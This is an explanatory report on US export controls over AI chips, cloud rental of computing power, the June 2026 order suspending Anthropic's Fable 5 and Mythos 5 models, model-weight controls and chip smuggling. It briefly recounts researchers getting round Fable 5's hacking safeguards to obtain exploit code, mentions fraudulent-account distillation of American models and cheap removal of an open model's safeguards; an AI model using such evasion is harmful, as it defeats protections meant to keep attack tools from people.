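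The new restrictions use the list of countries under an American arms embargo to identify the customers they cover. The data centre can be in Malaysia, Norway or anywhere else abroad. Some early reports, including Johnson's, wrongly described the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

The rule makes the identity of whoever rents a chip's computing power a reason to withhold the chip, but it does not declare the rental itself an export. BIS had authority over the movement of chips long before cloud computing became a concern, which is probably why it could act without the Remote Access Security Act. The Wiley note concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it.

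The seller needs a licence only if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the data centre will serve such customers, or that this is highly likely. The access can be indirect, so the requirement may also cover an operator that sells its capacity to a reseller with Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns or controls them.

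The rule also covers a change of use, because an operator can change its plans after an innocent sale. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale, such as a firm that bought the servers second-hand.

The rule comes closest to regulating the rental itself when the use of the chips changes. Suppose the Singaporean company installs its chips in Malaysia for a local bank and, two years later, rents them to the Chinese-owned firm. The chips do not move or change owners, but a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, so BIS can require the company to get a licence for the new rental. The computing service was not subject to the EAR under the 2009 opinion, and formally it still is not.

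Operators cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into other products. The *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign-made goods with little American content, but it does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use. A covered American chip therefore remains controlled after a Malaysian or Taiwanese manufacturer has put it in a server.

### How large is a "significant" amount of computing?

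BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, the measure of computing power in the chip rules, is about 15,800 for H100. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports the same conversion, since it equates the 790,000,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule allotted to each middle-tier country with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The sum is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

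An operator can therefore supply Chinese customers with the computing power of about 760 H100s before crossing the threshold. With the older A100, whose TPP is 4,992, it could supply the power of about 2,400 chips.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of 2026, but a capable developer could still do serious work with it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that does arithmetic at the same speed but has slower links between chips. A similar run would take about five months on 760 H100s. A developer who stays within the threshold could therefore train a model that would have been strong two years ago, but could not train one of the largest current models in any reasonable time.

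TPP measures speed and does not reflect how long the tenant keeps the machines. A firm that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 256,000 chip-days of computing and stays under the threshold, while a firm that rents 5,000 for a month gets 150,000 and exceeds it. A speed threshold makes some sense if BIS is mainly worried about large training runs, which need many chips at once, but it makes less sense for experiments or for running a finished model.

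The rule counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from staying below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work between several buildings. Linked data centers are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. How the rule applies may therefore depend on the details of an operator's network.

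How to count several Chinese tenants in one building is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduces the control as covering access for "an entity", in the singular, but the threshold is an "aggregate" and Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Two unrelated firms with 400 H100s each are well under the limit separately but slightly over it together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

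There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user of an online shop or social network. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption helps Chinese retailers and social media companies with foreign customers, but chips that run a recommender can often train a language model too. An operator that relies on the exemption will need some way of knowing what its tenant is using the chips for.

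### Operators that already have the chips

Many data centres were serving Chinese customers before the rule existed. An operator that was already above the threshold and wants to keep serving these customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Otherwise it must, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

That is an unusual way to enforce a licence requirement. A company that ships a chip without a necessary licence can expect a fine or a prosecution. The operator in this case may have bought its chips and signed its contracts when no licence was necessary, and continuing to run the chips would not obviously count as a new transfer. BIS probably threatened the operator's future supply because it had doubts about punishing past conduct, or because it could not easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

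In the rule, BIS nevertheless makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". They matter to an operator deciding whether to apply, because by applying it tells BIS what it has been doing.

The May 2026 guidance makes this awkward for BIS. It let bona fide operators keep using chips already in place, but it also pointed companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. A commentary on Mondaq described that referral as a possible sign of more enforcement. The November rule gives operators that relied on the permission some reason to feel misled, though BIS never promised the permission would last.

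How well the threat works will depend on the operator's plans. A company that means to install Nvidia's newest chips every couple of years has strong reason not to risk losing access to them for one tenant. An operator that has finished building, and whose chips will be useful for another four years, may prefer the tenant's rent. It would still be taking some risk, because chips fail and servers need repairs. BIS says it may put foreign companies that evade the rule on the Entity List, which would make American replacement parts much harder to get.

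### Five more countries, and chips made to order

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

For these countries, BIS can examine a sale before the chips leave, when it has the most influence over the buyer. The Singaporean company in the example must now apply for its chips, and BIS can ask about its tenants before it approves the sale. According to Stan, the exemption for American-headquartered buyers requires a monthly report from the supplier. The exemption does not apply to § 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia may receive its chips without a country licence but still be unable to rent a large cluster to a Chinese firm.

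The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned host governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. Malaysia has no duty under American law to police its data centres, but it has a reason to do so because it wants to keep receiving chips for them.

The rule also covers companies that design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in a place that faces a licence requirement for AI chips, the factory can no longer use some of the ways BIS previously allowed it to show that the chip is not a controlled data-centre processor. The same change applies to companies that package chips. Without it, a firm that lost access to rented machines might have found it easier to order its own chips.

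### Is the rule justified?

BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the rules on sales. It fears that customers will use rented chips to train or run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, espionage, cyberattacks or disinformation. If a Chinese company could do these things with a chip it owned in Malaysia, it could do them just as well with one it rented there, so a government with that fear seems to have little reason to forbid the sale but permit the rental.

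Renting out chips differs from selling them in several ways, not all of which favour the rule. An operator can disconnect a tenant in minutes, whereas a chip that has been sold is out of the seller's control. The operator can also, at least in principle, see how many machines the tenant uses and for how long. A government that wanted to know what Chinese developers were doing might prefer them to use a data centre run by someone else. A Chinese developer that can rent good American chips also has less reason to use worse Chinese ones, which would help Chinese chipmakers improve them.

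These are respectable arguments for supervised rental, but rental before November 2026 was mostly unsupervised. The closest the United States came to a supervised system was a 2024 proposal to identify customers, which the government never adopted. A tenant could leave with its model weights before the government knew the tenant existed. BIS could still use the new licences to create something like supervision, by requiring operators to keep records and report on their tenants. Case-by-case review allows BIS to set such conditions, but also to refuse nearly every application.

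Companies will respond formally in comments due in January. Morrison Foerster expects disputes about the level of the threshold and how to add up linked sites, and urges companies to consider raising both issues. Operators based outside the United States could also complain that they need a country licence to receive chips, while an American competitor in the same Malaysian industrial park does not. BIS would presumably reply, correctly, that it can inspect and punish the American company much more easily, but the foreign operators would still be at a disadvantage.

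The work of checking customers may prove the most serious practical objection. A cloud operator can have thousands of tenants, some of which are resellers with tenants of their own. It must now find out where each large customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and keep that information up to date as companies change hands. ABC News summarises the new rule as requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China to identify their end users. The 2024 proposal would have required much the same of American providers, and § 744.24 also requires it of foreign providers that want the chips.

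### Who can still rent

A Chinese company can still rent up to the threshold from more than one operator. If each data centre is separate and supplies Chinese customers with less computing power than 760 H100s, none of them needs a licence under § 744.24. This is a poor way to train a single large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and long-distance connections slow them down. It works much better for running an existing model, since each site can hold a copy and answer a share of the questions.

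The method would be clumsy at the scale of present demand. Chinese firms would need about 880 unconnected data centres to place 670,000 H100-equivalents in lots of 760. Richardson and colleagues found 775 data-centre projects in their entire survey of sites outside the United States. The threshold can therefore exempt small customers and still affect most of the rented computing power, if The Substrate's estimate is even roughly right and the operators comply.

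The new control does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes it as a measure on "overseas data centers", and it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. An American company that buys a chip for a site in Virginia does none of these, so it can rent that chip to a customer in Beijing unless some other rule applies. This gap is strange, because Virginia is where American officials could most easily enforce a ban. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close the gap, because the Act concerns the foreign user's access to the chip rather than the chip's movement.

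The rule is weakest against operators that need nothing from American suppliers. A data centre in a third country could use chips designed by a Chinese company and made in a Chinese factory. If the factory used American machines, BIS might well claim jurisdiction over the chips under the foreign direct product rule, but it could not stop the supply by refusing Nvidia a licence. An operator that already owns all the American chips it needs is in a similar position until it has to replace them. In both cases the United States would have to threaten something else, such as action against the operator's bank or its host government.

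A Chinese company may also benefit from American computing without chips or a data centre of its own. It can pay for answers from a finished American model, while the developer handles the hardware.

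## Can a government decide who may use an AI model?

Most people who use a powerful AI model never have a copy of it. The developer runs the model on servers it owns or rents, and users send questions and get answers over the internet. A developer that hosts its model this way can close any user's account. If it publishes the model's weights, it loses that control, because anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy without the developer's help.

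A government that can give orders to a hosted model's developer can decide, at least roughly, who uses the model. The United States did this for eighteen days in June 2026.

### The Fable and Mythos order

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

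Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The government uses such letters to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Anthropic could no longer give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times (2026), which relied on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

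The order covered many people who live in the United States. Under the EAR, foreign persons include anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a German student in Boston, or to let its foreign employees use the models.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The order required only one company in California to comply, whereas the chip controls depend on a chain of sellers in several countries, any of whom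 may cheat.

The government restored access to the two models separately. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government restored Mythos 5 first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

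On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The licence requirement gave him a strong position in the talks because Anthropic was losing business every day they lasted.

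### How dangerous was the flaw?

The two sides never agreed on this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. It later ran the same task on other models, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it named the models it tested, while the letter of 12 June gave no details of the danger.

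Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised this point with Lutnick in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard.

Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. In August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's label to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That ruling concerned another department's decision, so it is weak evidence of Commerce's motives. The treatment of OpenAI, Anthropic's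 main competitor, is some evidence against a grudge. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. The government evidently wanted a say over both companies' models, though it used a compulsory order only against Anthropic.

### Did the law allow it?

Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

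Neither fits a ban on all foreigners very well. The EAR provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. The four House members asked whether Commerce had skipped both steps.

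BIS has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies, but usually about sales to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown reaches a similar conclusion in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), although it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its fear of foreign intelligence services.

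A defender of the order could argue that a ban limited to Russia would not have kept the models from a Russian intelligence officer posing as a Canadian, if Anthropic could not tell the difference. This is a fair reason for a broad order, but it also applies to Americans, since the officer could pose as one just as easily.

#### What did Anthropic export?

A licence requirement under the EAR applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers. The letter relied on two kinds of export. In an ordinary export, somebody sends an item out of the country. In a deemed export, somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in Houston shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China.

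Anthropic probably does neither when Fable 5 answers a question. The user receives text and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Its advisory opinions on cloud computing, which it has never withdrawn, also treat remote use of software as a service that the EAR does not cover.

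Commerce would probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It would argue that if a foreign laboratory can recover much of a model's ability this way, access to the model amounts to a release of it.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write and read source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. Someone with enough skill and patience can work back from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR's definition of a deemed export excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a hosted model one.

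This comparison helps Anthropic only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code to someone in Germany is an ordinary export. For users abroad, the critics have to rely on the cloud opinions and on the fact that Anthropic sends those users answers rather than software.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might use § 734.7, which excludes published software and technology from the EAR. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument that users never receive the model, because if they don't, Anthropic has not published it to them. The exclusion therefore probably would not have covered Fable 5, though it might protect particular answers, such as an explanation of a flaw already in a public database. It also matters a great deal for open-weight models.

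#### The government's best argument

Commerce has a stronger argument if it starts from the outputs users receive. The EAR define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and the control list includes some tools for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 writes a working attack program for a user in Minsk, Anthropic has plainly sent something to Minsk. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such outputs. Nobody can know beforehand which questions will produce them, so if the filters are unreliable, the only sure way to prevent the export is to cut off the user.

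The letter did not contain this argument. It named the two models rather than any kind of output, and did not identify which controlled items the outputs would help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that outputs not yet created provide at most potential access. Even if one accepts the government's theory, it supports an order about attack code far better than one that stopped Canadian lawyers from using the models to draft documents.

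A control on the model's weights would have had a stronger legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so, as Rozenshtein points out, such a control would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to repair the filters.

The government could have tried sanctions law instead. The Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute forbids restrictions on "informational materials". Congress could settle the matter by passing a version of the Remote Access Security Act like the House's, but the Senate's version would not cover finished models.

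Under the current text, the critics are probably right that access alone is not an export. But the government's weaker legal position mattered little in June, because a company that defied the order risked prosecution if it turned out to be wrong about the law. Anthropic complied within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the evidence and the procedure but accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear standards.

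#### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and that the model and its answers were informational materials. *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company also asked the court to restore its access while the case continued.

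Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No ruling in the case is publicly known. The government can argue there is nothing left to decide, and Legion can answer that Commerce could send the same letter again. American courts sometimes accept that argument, and Lutnick strengthened it by reserving the right to revise the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Until a court decides the point, other developers have to assume they could receive such a letter too.

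### How developers exclude customers themselves

Developers were turning foreign customers away well before the government ordered it. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its developer service in July 2024. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse companies majority-owned by groups from places where it does not sell, such as China. The Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia would fail that test, as it fails BIS's headquarters test for buying chips.

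Sanctions oblige American companies to refuse customers in a few countries, but developers have mostly excluded Chinese customers by choice. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, which warns investors that future rules could restrict the company from serving users linked to China. The warning suggests that existing law does not do so.

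A developer can check where a connection appears to come from, which bank issued the payment card and a business customer's registration papers. These checks indicate a customer's location reasonably well and its ownership less well. They do not establish anyone's citizenship, which is why Anthropic could exclude Chinese companies in 2025 but could not comply selectively with an order about foreign nationals in 2026.

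A customer that fails the checks may try to hide its identity by using accounts in false names or connecting through an intermediary in a permitted country. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes in its November report on Chinese models that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies to collect answers from American models.

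Resale is harder to police because so much of it is legitimate. Thousands of companies build products on another developer's model and sell them to their own customers, so the person using the model is often not the developer's customer. A Singaporean software company may be honest about who owns it but know very little about its users. The developer can require the company by contract to exclude certain people, but whether they are excluded depends on how well the company checks its users.

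#### What leaves with the answers

Distillation makes these leaks more serious than the loss of a few subscriptions. A developer can stop future answers by closing a false account, but a rival that has already collected enough answers can keep training on them.

In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese developers had run campaigns that used many thousands of fraudulent accounts and produced millions of exchanges with its models. Two months later the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models.

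The numbers of accounts and exchanges do not establish that much. A few million good answers can teach a model a particular skill, such as writing code in a certain style, but the rival still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. It is hard to tell from outside how much distillation contributed to each Chinese model. Developers also have a commercial reason to accuse competitors of copying, though the accusation may still be true.

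American law offers weak remedies against a company that has no office in the United States. The developer can sue for breach of its terms of service but will struggle to collect damages. If access to a model were an export, opening an account under false details would also violate export controls, and BIS could respond by putting the company on the Entity List. Several leading Chinese developers already do without American goods as far as they can, so the threat would worry some of them more than others.

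### Controlling the weights

The United States has tried once to control model weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. Sending these weights to any destination would have required a licence, with some exceptions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the bureau chose to control model weights. A model's basic architecture is often public, or at least easier to work out than the weights are to train. Training the weights takes a developer months of work on thousands of chips. The bureau wanted American companies to store weights abroad only under strict security, because each foreign copy was another opportunity for theft.

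The entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A common estimate of the operations in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights that the model uses at each step, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at each step and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. BIS was aiming at a handful of the largest models and not at the ordinary work of the industry.

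BIS never enforced the entry and dropped it with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control on weights was still in the text of the regulations in June 2026, so Lutnick might have invoked it against Anthropic. But he would have had to revive a rule the administration had publicly condemned, and the control would have applied to the weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

#### Why nobody can recall a published model

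The entry did not cover open-weight models. BIS could hardly have included them, because the EAR exclude published technology, and model weights posted for anyone to download are published.

The practical obstacle is greater than the legal one. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government could order an American website to remove the file, and new users would have to look elsewhere. The order would not affect copies people had already downloaded, and they could share those copies with others.

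A developer can disconnect users of a hosted model, but it cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, because that model runs without a connection to the developer. Moonshot, for example, could not recall Kimi K3 even if the Chinese government ordered it to. China has proposed export controls on some AI technologies, but the draft exempts technology that is already public.

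BIS could try to stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights by sending it an is-informed letter before the release. The developer would then have to weigh the risk of prosecution against a promising constitutional defence. BIS would have no hope of getting Moonshot to obey such an order.

The pseudonymous essay *The Wrong Lever* argues that the June order will push people towards models that no government can switch off. The argument has some logic, since a company that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to keep an open model in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries do the same, but they warn that this reserve is politically vulnerable, because governments may restrict the use of Chinese models even if they cannot remove them.

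#### The encryption precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges in January 1996, by which time people all over the world were using PGP.

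The rules restricted software on a disk but not in a printed book, so PGP's supporters published its source code as books, took them to Europe and scanned them into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case. Before it could, in January 2000, the government relaxed the rules and let people post encryption source code publicly as long as they notified the government.

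The controls failed against a free program with no customers to lose, but they worked for years against companies with products to sell. This history therefore doesn't prove that governments cannot control software, though people often cite it as proof. American browser makers shipped browsers with strong encryption at home and weaker ones abroad, with secret keys only 40 bits long. There are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, such keys, and in 1995 a French researcher found the right one for a test message in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. Millions of people abroad used that weaker protection because their browser's maker obeyed American law.

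Weights are less clearly speech than source code. A programmer can read source code and learn how an encryption method works, but nobody can read a model's trillions of weights that way. A court might therefore allow a control on weights that it would reject for a program like Bernstein's. Such a ruling would help the government only with developers it can take to court.

### Turning to users at home

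Export controls are also difficult to apply to a Chinese open-weight model because the file is coming into the United States. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it goods subject to the EAR, but the listing does not forbid them to download its model.

American companies use such models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months studying three examples: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, developer of the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry also examined whether American developers offer a real alternative to cheap Chinese models. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they cost little, are easy to adapt and perform nearly as well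 as the best American systems.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States. One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to the House report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer or had a continuing contract with one. In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

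The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's. Small American telephone companies bought its cheap equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen point out that a model is worse in one respect, because it does not stay in one place as a telephone mast does. An engineer can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the buyer of that product may not know where the model came from.

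The comparison with Huawei is in other respects weaker than the chairmen suggest. Huawei's customers depended on it for updates and repairs, whereas Airbnb runs its copy of Qwen on American servers and needs nothing further from Alibaba. Running the model there does not by itself send any data to China. The chairmen's better argument is that a model may carry hidden behaviour from its training that ordinary tests do not detect. That is a reason to keep it away from a power grid, but a less convincing reason to stop a company from using it to summarise complaints about holiday flats.

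The chairmen want to work with allies and penalize those who illicitly copy American models, but several of their other remedies would apply within the United States. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Such a rule would be among the easiest to enforce against federal contractors, because they are under American law, want further contracts, and can be required to list the models they use. It would be much harder to enforce against a small company that bought a chatbot from a supplier without knowing which model it used. Commerce also has powers over foreign communications technology that, unlike the EAR, were designed for imports.

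Controls on American users may reduce the risks to American systems. They would have little effect on the developer, because Alibaba loses no revenue when a company that paid nothing stops using its model. They also do not reach users abroad, and an American rule on federal contracts would not have deterred the attacker in the chairmen's own example. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

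The report also contains an uncomfortable comparison with the June order. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the chairmen, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

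A government can still try to control the hardware that runs the copy. Each H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that takes up 1.4 terabytes needs at least eighteen of them to load. That is out of reach for most individuals, but it is far fewer than the 760 or so that an overseas data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

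## How do controlled chips still reach buyers the law excludes?

A buyer that cannot lawfully get AI chips may still get them by hiding who it is or where the chips will go. Moving a controlled item to a user or place that its licence or the rules forbid is called diversion. In the running example, the Singaporean company would divert its chips if it told the seller they were for a data centre in Malaysia and then shipped them to Shenzhen.

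American law fully covers this case, because the shipment to Shenzhen is an unlicensed re-export. But the violation is hard to detect and act on, because American officials need local consent to investigate in Malaysia, where the servers were last seen, in Singapore, where the invoices are, and in China, where the real buyer is.

### Intermediaries and false end users

Server makers are supposed to turn away customers they know are barred from buying, so a diverter needs a company with a clean record to place the order and pose as the end user. That company may be a real business earning a commission, a shell with a rented office, or a foreign subsidiary of the true buyer.

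Prosecutors in New York describe the use of intermediary companies in a case about servers made by Super Micro, a Californian firm. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the firm, and two other men for conspiring to send servers to China. They allegedly sold through a pass-through company that hid the Chinese customers, and set out dummy servers for inspectors after the real machines had left. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed officials and others, reports that the pass-through company was based in Bangkok and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. Super Micro says the men broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

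Each extra company between the seller and the user makes enforcement harder. An honest seller three sales away from the user may not know where its goods end up, and the rules on end use mostly punish people who know. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that leaks probably come from a "customer's customer's customer". If those customers are in different countries, an investigator needs help from each country's government to read their books.

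BIS can add a front company to the Entity List after finding it, but the buyer can register another. One Pakistani military supplier has been on the list since 2014 but kept buying American goods through other firms, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS was still adding the supplier's alleged fronts to the list in 2024.

### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS relied largely on press reports about individual smugglers and sellers, which provide limited evidence.

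A month later the Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same rate. The annual figure is reasonably close to the CNAS median, although both estimates rely on what smugglers and their customers were willing to tell outsiders.

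C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, counted only what it could document. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the shipments would have held about 450 chips. The two counts together are less than half a per cent of the CNAS median for a single year. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

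The Super Micro case suggests that the gap is not the result of CNAS guessing far too high. Prosecutors value the servers in that case at about $2.5 billion. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, that one alleged conspiracy involved 40,000 to 67,000 chips. A jury has yet to hear the evidence, and the alleged sales ran over more than one year, but tens of thousands of chips a year now looks more like a minimum than a wild guess. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites experts who put the total at "perhaps hundreds of thousands", though this adds little if they were relying on the same reports.

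The remaining dispute over chip smuggling is about how much occurs. Nvidia long disputed that there was much. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, and the company argued that smuggled chips were a poor choice for a data centre because it would not service them. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with the law.

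Nvidia's billing practice helps explain the Singapore revenue that some people took as a sign of smuggling. The company recorded about 18% of its revenue for the 2025 financial year as coming from Singapore, but it assigns revenue to the place where it sends the invoice. Nvidia says that shipments to customers in Singapore made up only 2% of the total (Fortune, 2025). Most of the chips billed there went somewhere else, and many of those destinations were legal.

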